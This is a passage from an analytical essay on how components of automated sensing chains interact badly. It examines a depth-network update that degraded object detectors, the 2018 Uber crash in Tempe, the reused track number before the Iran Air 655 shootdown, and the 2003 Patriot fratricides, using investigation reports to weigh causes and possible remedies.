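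Under a memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must also reuse existing documents when another service has already cleared a component. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The rule is reasonable, because a weapon can't protect anyone while it is stuck in review. But the new depth network had the same architecture and output format as the old one and a better score, so a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect new risk before retesting the detectors. Automatically running the whole chain on stored recordings after each change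 would take far less time than a full review and might catch most such cases.

### The three questions applied to the depth chain

No component in this chain broke. The new depth network beat the old one on its own test, and the detectors were trained the same way as before. Wu and colleagues set no minimum score for the detectors. If they had required, say, 30 points on pedestrians, Point-RCNN would have met the requirement before the update and failed it afterwards, and an investigator might have blamed the detector for a change that somebody else made upstream. This is the pattern Leveson describes as component interaction, although it occurred in a laboratory and caused no injuries.

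The general warning that changing anything changes everything had already been published. Qian and colleagues wrote more specifically in 2020 that training a depth network on disparity makes its errors worse for distant objects, which comes close to predicting the result for cars. The decline in detection of nearby pedestrians was much harder to foresee, because the depth estimates for those pedestrians had improved.

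Comparing the two detectors' outputs would have been a poor safeguard, because both used the same depth map and both lost accuracy on cars. The researchers found the losses by comparing detections with labelled images, which a crew doesn't have during an engagement. An independent range measurement from a radar or laser could expose bad depth estimates for distant cars during operation. It would not reveal the errors on nearby pedestrians, where the depth estimates were good and the errors came from what the detector had learned.

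## The Tempe crash of 2018, where reclassification reset the tracker

The new depth network caused problems during training in a laboratory, but in Tempe, Arizona, two stages of a car's sensing chain interacted badly on a public road, in less than six seconds. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

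Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the system's log of how it had classified Herzberg and predicted her path. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) lists the main entries. Few fatal accidents have left such a detailed public record of how a classifier and a tracker interact.

They mention machine learning only in general terms, as something developers of such systems rely on, and don't state which stages of this one were learned. The classifier very probably was, because that was the usual way to build one by 2018. The rules that turned its labels into predicted paths look hand-written. If both inferences are right, the learned classifier set off the trouble and a hand-written rule made it dangerous.

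### From first detection to impact

The car carried a roof-mounted lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. The system combined their data to label each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the system assumed it would stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity if it kept applying the label "pedestrian", but it never applied that label to Herzberg.

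She was walking from the car's left to its right. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) in the right-hand of two through lanes.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, about 107 metres away; radar estimates a speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | System treats her as a new object with no history or velocity |
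| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No history after the new label |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Car is 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, along the left lane when the label holds | No history after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No history after the new label |
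| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

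The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed from 45 to 39 mph, but mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The radar estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system lost that estimate when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, because it treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. The prediction at 1.5 seconds did more harm. The system classed her as a stationary obstacle and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking in. Three-tenths of a second later, she had moved far enough to block that path.

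By then only hard braking could have helped, and Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the system held back its brakes for that second while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled nearly 19 metres during it. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the system would brake. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

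*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to clear the car. At a brisk 1.5 metres per second, that would have taken less than half a second.

### Why a new label erased her motion

Whenever the classifier changed an object's label, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The NTSB doesn't give Uber's reason for this rule, but it can prevent two kinds of error. A tracker often follows the centre of an object, and the estimated position of the centre depends on the object's assumed size. If a label changes from a four-metre car to a two-metre bicycle, the estimated centre can jump by a metre between two scans a tenth of a second apart, which would look like movement at 10 metres per second. A new label may also mean that the tracker has mixed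 up two objects, so that the old positions belong to something else. Discarding the old positions loses little useful information if labels rarely change.

A small invented tracker shows what happens when they change often. Suppose a lidar measures a pedestrian's sideways position ten times a second, with a standard error of 20 centimetres, while she crosses at 1.5 metres per second. The tracker fits a straight line through the positions it has kept, and the slope of the line is her estimated speed. For n positions taken T seconds apart, each with standard error σ, the standard error of the speed is

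(σ / T) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

| Positions kept | Standard error of the speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.03 |

To avoid reacting to noise, the tracker treats an object as moving only if its estimated speed is at least twice the standard error. An estimate of 1.5 metres per second passes that test with five positions but fails with four. If the label changes after every fourth position, the tracker never has more than four to work with, so it will usually predict that she is standing still, however long it tracks her. The 40 positions that the lidar measures in four seconds would together give her speed to within a few centimetres per second.

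In this example, a classifier that wrongly labelled her a vehicle in every scan would leave the speed estimate intact, while one that labelled her correctly in three scans out of four would ruin it, because each mistake causes two resets. A team that scored the classifiers one scan at a time would still prefer the second. Sculley and colleagues warned about this entanglement.

Some of the wrong predictions in the Tempe log had causes other than the resets. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", and the system kept predicting that Herzberg would travel along the left lane even as she walked across it. It had up to a second of her positions by then, but it seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds the label stayed at "other", and the system predicted that objects with that label would stay still, whatever their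 history. The NTSB blames the wrong predictions on a combination of the missing history, the wrong labels and the lack of any provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the rule. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, the system kept an object's previous positions even if the label changed. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, and the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the new software also classified Herzberg correctly, at a distance of 88 metres, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists other changes, so the simulation can't show how much difference the retained history made. Designers can also keep several possible labels for each object, with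 a probability for each, so that a change in the most likely label doesn't erase the velocity estimate.

### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking used a radar and a camera and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to disable these functions whenever Uber's system took control. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize their commands if both systems tried to brake.

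Perrow's complaint about redundancy is that it creates new interactions, as this redundant safety device would have done. The engineers anticipated both problems and disabled the device. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed priority rules with Volvo, and by December both systems were running together. The companies fixed the conflict within nine months of the crash, but neither had fixed it before testing on public roads.

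Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the function's stated limit, when the brakes would have come on. Independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, support Volvo's result. When Thatcham drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

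The factory braking system would probably have saved the pedestrian, or at least reduced the force of the impact. It had its own sensors, classifier and access to the brakes, so it could have acted without any comparison between its output and that of Uber's system. However, a false alarm in the factory system could make the car brake sharply for no reason, even when Uber's system had a better plan.

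### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

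The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. (Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that rarely fails.) Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and its managers rarely watched recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her system that could impair judgement.

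Marc Green, a commentator on the case, disputes this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He agrees with the investigators that dozens of uneventful trips around the same route had made the operator less vigilant, but finds it inexplicable that they then named her as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor. He has a point, because the NTSB itself writes that humans are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. The operator did break a clear rule against using a phone, but her inattention explains only why nobody corrected the chain's mistake.

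Uber could justify the one-second delay, the refusal to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable and the disabled factory brake only if the operator was watching the road. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, after a new tablet had made it easier to record events during the drive. The second person's job had been to make those records, but they could also have spotted a hazard or noticed the operator's phone. Removing them weakened every other safeguard, even though the code stayed the same. New software could also go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests, as Macrae reports, so Uber had no routine step that was bound to expose a bad interaction between stages.

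### What a weapon tracker might share

The Tempe record doesn't show how military trackers handle a change of label, but a weapon's sensing chain may link its classifier and tracker in a similar way. If the classifier's label selects the tracker's motion model, an unstable label can disturb a track even if no rule discards the object's history when the label changes. For example, suppose the label switches from missile to airliner while the object is turning sharply. The airliner model doesn't allow for such a turn, so the next detection falls outside the area the tracker searches, and the tracker starts a new track. Unstable labels are most likely for distant or unusual objects, because the classifier has little information about them.

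A radar that measures the Doppler shift of an echo can get an object's closing speed from a single look, so a reset would lose less information than it did with Uber's lidar. The radar still needs successive positions to calculate the object's speed across the line of sight and to infer where it came from.

The car's chain lost evidence that Herzberg was moving into danger. A weapon's chain that restarts a track might instead lose evidence that an aircraft is harmless, such as an earlier IFF reply or ten minutes of flight along an airliner's route. Weapon designers also have to trade delay against false alarms, including false tracks like those involved in the Patriot shootdowns. Because a battery or a ship runs several transmitters close together, its crew may have the same reason as Uber to switch one off.

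### The three questions applied to Tempe

Most of the chain met its specification. The sensors worked, and Uber had designed the tracker to discard history, the system to delay braking and the factory brake to stay off. The NTSB gives no required accuracy for the classifier, so nobody can say whether its changing labels counted as a failure. Within the chain, the events look like the component interaction that Leveson describes. The accident as a whole also depended on the operator failing to do her job. Counting the classifier as failed too gives the two failures that Perrow's definition requires, but their combination was hardly unanticipated, because Uber had put the operator there to catch the system's mistakes.

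Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, but the software made no provision for it. Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. That description is fair for the accident as a whole but less certain for the reset, because the investigators cite no earlier warning that changing labels could hide a person's movement. Uber's engineers could still have found the rule in their own design.

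No check inside Uber's system caught the error. The trade publication METRO Magazine reported from the preliminary findings that the system recorded no faults or diagnostic messages. Software could easily detect that an object's classification had switched several times in about a second between vehicle and unknown, and treat this as a sign of trouble even without knowing the right label. The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't alert the operator until a second later, when it was too late for her to respond. Uber had also switched off the car's factory braking system, which could have braked based on its own detections.

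## Iran Air 655 and the reused track number

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was tracking an airliner over the Persian Gulf when the ship's combat system changed the airliner's track number. The system kept the airliner's history, unlike Uber's, which kept following the same woman but discarded her history whenever her label changed. Another ship then reported a different aircraft, more than 100 nautical miles away, under the airliner's old number. A few minutes later the Vincennes shot the airliner down.

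The cruiser's sensing chain had no learned components. Its radar, tracker and data links followed written rules, and people judged what kind of aircraft each track represented. The case therefore tests whether undeclared consumers, who use an output without its maintainers' knowledge, can cause trouble without machine learning.

### What the crew believed

The Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. An IFF console briefly showed a reply code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and word spread that an F-14 was approaching. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and several crew members came to believe it was speeding up and descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key seven minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft, and two missiles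 killed all 290 people on board.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) established from the ship's data tapes that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The investigators could not fully explain why the ship's crew thought it was descending. Rogers later offered an explanation that begins with the track number. Dotterway (1992) interviewed him and set out the explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

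### Two aircraft called 4474

Warships in the area shared their tracks over a data network called Link 11. Each track had a four-digit number, and each ship assigned numbers from its own block. When two ships reported the same aircraft under different numbers, the Vincennes's Aegis combat system matched the tracks and kept one number.

| Time (GMT) | Step | Fuller official text | Redacted official text | Rogers's account, in Dotterway |
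|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Vincennes reports the airliner as 4474 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 06:48 | The frigate Sides reports it as 4131; Vincennes adopts 4131 and drops 4474 | Yes | Blank | Yes; Sides took 4131 from outside its block |
| 06:51 | HMS Manchester reports a friendly strike aircraft as 4474, 100 to 120 miles away | Yes | Blank | Yes; an A-6 numbered by the destroyer Spruance |
| 06:52 | A Vincennes operator calls up 4474 for five seconds | Yes: 110 miles away, 11,900 feet, 448 knots | Yes, with the same figures | Not mentioned as such |
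| About 06:52 | Rogers asks, "What is 4474 doing?" | No | No | Yes |
| About 06:52 | Someone keys in 4474 and reports a descent | No | No | Yes: from 12,000 feet, at 459 knots |

Dotterway worked from the redacted text that the Department of Defense had made public, so she relied on Rogers's account of the merged tracks and of HMS Manchester's reuse of the number. The fuller text confirms both. She also tried to show statistically that 4474 had come to refer to a second aircraft. The correlation between altitude and range was −0.997 without the five-second lookup and −0.293 with it. This analysis adds little, because the airliner was between 20 and 25 miles away, so a range of 110 miles already proves that the number referred to another aircraft.

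The official evidence ends with the lookup. It includes only one altitude for the distant aircraft, which can't show whether it was descending, and no record of what the operator told anyone. The investigators couldn't recover console actions for Rogers or the two officers beside him. Rogers also stood to benefit from this version, since it would mean that his crew's false reports were accurate readings of the wrong aircraft.

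The investigators considered a mix-up of track numbers and ruled it out because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. They were right about 4131, but 4474 had been assigned to two aircraft.

### Correct data about the wrong aircraft

After the merge, the Vincennes sent the message "drop track 4474" over the link, so the computers on the network registered the number as free. People who had heard the number on a voice circuit or written it down received no such message. According to Rogers, Aegis didn't alert operators when it changed a number, though one operator later recalled noticing the change while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away.

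Whether the change mattered depended on how an operator looked up a track. Selecting a symbol with the cursor gave him the aircraft at that position, while typing a track number gave him whichever aircraft had that number at the time. Between 06:48 and 06:51, typing 4474 would presumably have found nothing, and the empty reply would have made him look again. Once HMS Manchester had joined the link, typing 4474 returned a complete and accurate record of a friendly aircraft. The range would have revealed the mistake, but an operator asked for the altitude might not have read the range.

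Calling these operators undeclared consumers is a slight stretch, because the designers of Aegis obviously expected people to use track numbers and provided a keypad for entering them. The term fits better from the side of the ship that reassigned 4474, where nobody had any way to know that people on the Vincennes still used the number for the airliner. Aegis did have a more stable identifier, an internal storage number that, by Rogers's account, stayed the same from detection to impact, but operators couldn't see it.

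The false F-14 report probably arose in a similar way, and the official evidence for this is better. The operator's IFF set accepted replies only from a chosen area. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. If so, the reply was genuine and the operator attached it to the wrong aircraft.

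The ship's voice circuits had undeclared consumers. The crew's instructions reserved internal circuit 15 for a few coordinators, but people at many other stations had also connected to it. The load degraded the circuit so badly that the crew had to switch back and forth between it and a second circuit during the engagement.

### The same fault in a learned classifier

Suppose a classifier for small boats sends the code 3 for a fishing boat and 4 for a patrol boat. Its developers add a class for trawlers and renumber the list, so that 4 now means a fishing boat and 5 a patrol boat. A neighbouring system that raises an alarm at every 4 still receives valid codes, but it now raises alarms about fishing boats and ignores patrol boats. An engineer could find this fault by comparing the old and new lists. Something very similar happened with track number 4474.

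A change in the training labels is harder to find. If the people who label the images start counting armed fishing boats as patrol boats, the code and its name both stay the same after retraining. Most boats get the same label as before, and the meaning of "patrol boat" has changed only for the few in dispute. The record for 4474 included a range that made no sense for the airliner, but a label or a score of 0.9 includes no similar clue that its meaning has changed, and nobody would think to send a "drop" message for the old meaning.

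### Stress and expectation

The investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories disagreed with the tapes. On their advice, the investigators suggested a different explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The tactical information coordinator, who reported air tracks over the voice circuit, was sure that the aircraft was an F-14. He reported that it was descending, reportedly shouting by the end, while his own console should have shown its altitude rising. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. The ship was turning so hard at the time that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

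Dotterway thinks the investigators made too much of stress, and blames the failure to tell two aircraft apart. The crew's recollections support her better than her statistics do. They remembered a speed of about 445 knots, which is close to the distant aircraft's 448. The airliner's logged speed never passed 385 before the missiles hit. One operator recalled that the airliner reached 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and then began to descend, but it was actually at 8,400 feet. Someone who read 11,900 feet from the wrong track and then 9,000 from the right one would have seen a drop of almost 3,000 feet, even if neither aircraft was descending.

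The timing is a problem for Rogers's account, though. The number 4474 disappeared from the system forty seconds after the lookup, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. The investigators found that the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about that time. The coordinator made his false reports afterwards, when typing 4474 could no longer have misled him. He was also the operator who remembered the number changing.

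The crew's memories aren't very reliable either. Several crew members recalled that the airliner was at 7,800 feet shortly before the missiles hit. It was above 11,000 feet then, and passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit.

The investigators also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or that he may have confused the two on his display. An approaching aircraft's range decreases, so "eleven, ten, nine" without units on a bad circuit could sound like a descent from 11,000 feet. This would be a spoken version of the problem Sculley and colleagues warn about, in which bare numbers are passed along without any indication of what they measure.

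The reused track number may well have first led crew members to believe the airliner was descending when it was about 20 miles away, but expectation or misheard ranges better explain that belief in the last half-minute. The record shows that the crew could have confused the two aircraft, but not that the confusion reached Rogers. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The head of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, given how little time Rogers had and how much else pointed to an attack.

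### What each remedy would have caught

A register of consumers lists every system and person that relies on an output, so that its maintainers know whom to warn before they change it. For track numbers, a thorough register would have included the voice circuits, the handwritten logs and the captain. Seeing this list, designers might have made Aegis announce that 4474 was now 4131. The register would also have shown the extra listeners on circuit 15. It would not have stopped another ship from using 4474, and people don't register the numbers they will later recall from memory. Logs of actual use can fill part of that gap. If a console records each query for a recently dropped number, its designers will learn that people still use old numbers.

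A versioned interface adds a mark to each output and changes the mark whenever the output's meaning changes. If the airliner had been 4474-A and the distant aircraft 4474-B, a console could have responded to a request for plain 4474 by showing that two aircraft had held that number. This would have caught the mix-up at the keypad, as long as the console still stored the first assignment. For a classifier, the version goes with every label, and the receiving system rejects versions that nobody has checked. This catches the renumbered list of boats, but it catches the changed training labels only if the makers realise that the meaning has changed and issue a new version number.

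Never reusing identifiers would have been the most reliable protection, because typing 4474 would then have found nothing. But the Vincennes's block ran from 4400 to 4576, at most 177 numbers, so a busy ship has to reuse them eventually. A waiting period before reuse is more practical. The number 4474 was back in use about three minutes after the Vincennes dropped it, and a ten-minute wait would have covered the rest of the engagement. But all the ships would have had to observe it, including those on other networks. The Spruance was in the Gulf of Oman, and by Rogers's account its track reached the Vincennes only because HMS Manchester passed it on.

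The investigation made three recommendations for Aegis, none of which dealt with renumbering. One was to make the IFF listening area follow the selected track, which would have removed the likely source of the F-14 report. Another was to consider showing altitude on the large screens. This would have helped whichever explanation is right, because Rogers could have seen the airliner climbing without relying on anyone's reports.

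### The three questions applied to Flight 655

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and described its handling of the merged track as correct. If the reused number misled the crew, that part of the accident was a component interaction of the kind Leveson describes, at least among the computers. By Rogers's account, the ships had also broken the numbering rules, since 4131 lay outside the Sides's block and 4474 belonged to the Vincennes. The crew also made mistakes with the IFF listening area, gave false altitude reports and failed to check them. Several failures combined in a way nobody seems to have expected, so the accident as a whole comes closer to Perrow's definition than the Tempe crash does.

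The Navy knew in general that track numbers could collide. It gave ships separate blocks for that reason, and the investigators had a name for the problem, "track crossover". Their exhibits also include a message about Aegis and the data link from a month before the shootdown, though they list it only by its title. Nothing in their findings shows that anyone had foreseen a merge freeing a number that the crew still had in mind. (Jeffrey Ding traces the accident further back, to how the Navy developed the software.)

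Several of the many cross-checks gave the right answer. The Vincennes was sending the airliner's rising altitude to other ships. On the Sides, 18 miles away, two men judged it was an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and one said they had told the officer in charge of tactics, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention to another aircraft. On the Vincennes, one man saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. But nothing in the system compared the altitude people were calling out with the altitude on the track.

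## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified two allied aircraft as missiles, and its crews shot them down. The shootdowns killed the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The error began in the software, unlike on the Vincennes, where the computers had the right altitude but part of the crew believed a wrong one.

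Patriot had no learned components; its classifier compared each track with hand-written criteria in the software. A battery consists of a radar, a control station with a small crew, and up to eight launchers, and it normally shares its tracks with a battalion headquarters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says in the public summary of a classified report that Patriot's job in Iraq was shooting down ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

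### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. It had just begun to descend and was at almost 18,000 feet when the missile hit. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

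The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. An aircraft descending towards an airfield near the battery could meet them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

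The actual limits are not public, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the software labels an object an anti-radiation missile if it is heading for the radar, descending, silent on IFF and flying at between 200 and 1,000 metres per second. A jet coming in to land towards the radar at 220 metres per second, with its IFF silent, would meet every condition. If all of Iraq's anti-radiation missiles flew faster than 500 metres per second, engineers could raise the lower limit to 500 and exclude the jet without missing any of those missiles.

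Several checks on both sides could have prevented the engagement:

| Cross-check | Input | Why it did not stop the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Ground test of Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF | The aircraft's IFF set before engine start | The set passed |
| British Rapier missile unit near the base | IFF replies from departing aircraft | It logged no fault, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission |
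| Cockpit warning | The state of the IFF set | Some power failures did not trigger it |
| Patriot's Mode 4 query | The aircraft's encrypted reply | The battery's equipment worked, but no reply came |
| Patriot's Mode 1 query | An unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider air picture | Tracks from battalion headquarters and other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
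| Patriot crew | The missile symbol and the missing IFF reply | Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

The missing IFF reply could not serve as an independent check on the label, because the software had already used it to choose the label. The Rapier unit would report a fault if it noticed one during its check, but the absence of a report didn't prove that the aircraft had answered. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange a query and a reply with a control authority after take-off.

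Some of the checks also depended on each other. The battery's own communications equipment was late to arrive, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It therefore had no data link to show it the wider air picture. The board believed that the missing equipment might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, in which case one late shipment disabled two checks. The two IFF modes may also have shared a weak point. The board thought the most likely fault was a power failure in the aircraft's IFF, and if that disabled both modes, loading the Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

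The American finding was narrower than the British one. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a news release carried in 2004, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement and that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it also listed those rules among eight contributory factors. The British finding is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and the criteria led the system to label an aircraft that did not reply as an attacking missile. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

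### What investigators said about the F/A-18

Much less is public about the second shootdown. Central Command released only a summary of its investigation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes that summary. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery mistook one of them, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, for an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and judged that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

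Operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't explain why an aircraft looked like a missile.

The second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Both batteries used the same type of radar and presumably the same criteria, so if one mislabelled an aircraft, the other was likely to do the same. It is also unclear from the Post's account whether the first battery's label had already reached the second over the network. If it had, the two agreed partly because the second repeated the first.

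### The false missile tracks

The rest of this account comes mainly from Riggs (2004), *Blue On Blue*, a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11. Robert Riggs had travelled with the Patriot battalion that later shot down the F/A-18, but left before the shootdown. In Kuwait before the invasion, he saw the battalion's radar screens show missiles that did not exist and sometimes show friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs afterwards that they had nearly shot down an F/A-18.

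Riggs relied on unnamed sources for the shootdown itself. They told him that White's aircraft appeared as a highly credible ballistic missile, unlike the false tracks the crews had seen before. Its symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it, and the software had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. This account fits the official summary, but Riggs is less reliable on the Tornado. He writes in one place that it appeared as a ballistic missile and in another as a cruise missile, whereas the British inquiry says it appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

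Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had criticised Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, proposed a cause for the false tracks. A radar measures range by timing its own echo. As Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, explains, two similar radars in the same operating mode may both track one aircraft. If a pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly after its own echo, the first radar may treat it as the echo of a more distant object. The false object, or ghost, appears in the same direction as the aircraft but farther away by

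extra range = (c × dt + dR) / 2

where c is the speed of light, dt is how much later the second radar sent its pulse, and dR is how much farther that pulse travelled to reach the aircraft. In Postol's worked example, the pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true echo. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the ghost is 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

The extra distance also changes the ghost's apparent height and speed. Suppose an aircraft flies level at a height of 10 kilometres and passes a radar at 250 metres per second, at a slant range of 15 kilometres (invented figures). Its ghost is twice as far away along the same line of sight, so it appears twice as high and twice as fast, at 20 kilometres and 500 metres per second. By the time the aircraft is 20 kilometres away, the ghost's height has fallen to 17.5 kilometres, although the aircraft itself has not descended at all.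 Postol calculated that for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, a ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. (His slides refer to Patriot's "artificial intelligence software", but the software followed written rules.)

This could explain the false tracks in Kuwait, where many batteries stood close together. It explains the loss of the F/A-18 less well, because an interceptor sent to a ghost 15 kilometres behind an aircraft would find nothing there. According to MIT Technology Review, the system may have correlated the false target with a real aircraft nearby and so identified the aircraft as a missile. But ghosts on radars in different places would appear along different lines of sight, which cross only at the aircraft. If several batteries really placed the missile at the same position, they were probably tracking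 the aircraft itself under the wrong label. Ghosts might have caused that label, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

The existence of the false tracks is better established than their cause. Riggs cites an internal Army briefing, posted online by mistake, which stated that a Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention false tracks and states that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed.

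### Why the checks failed for one aircraft and worked for the other

| Cross-check on White's aircraft | Input | Why it did not stop the engagement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second battery | Its own radar's view | It made the same mistake | Official summary |
| Command centre | Reports from both batteries | It took their agreement as confirmation | Official summary |
| Detailed track data | The object's measured speed | The missiles left before the crew could look | Riggs's sources |
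| Experience of false tracks | What earlier ghosts had looked like | This track looked more convincing | Riggs's sources |
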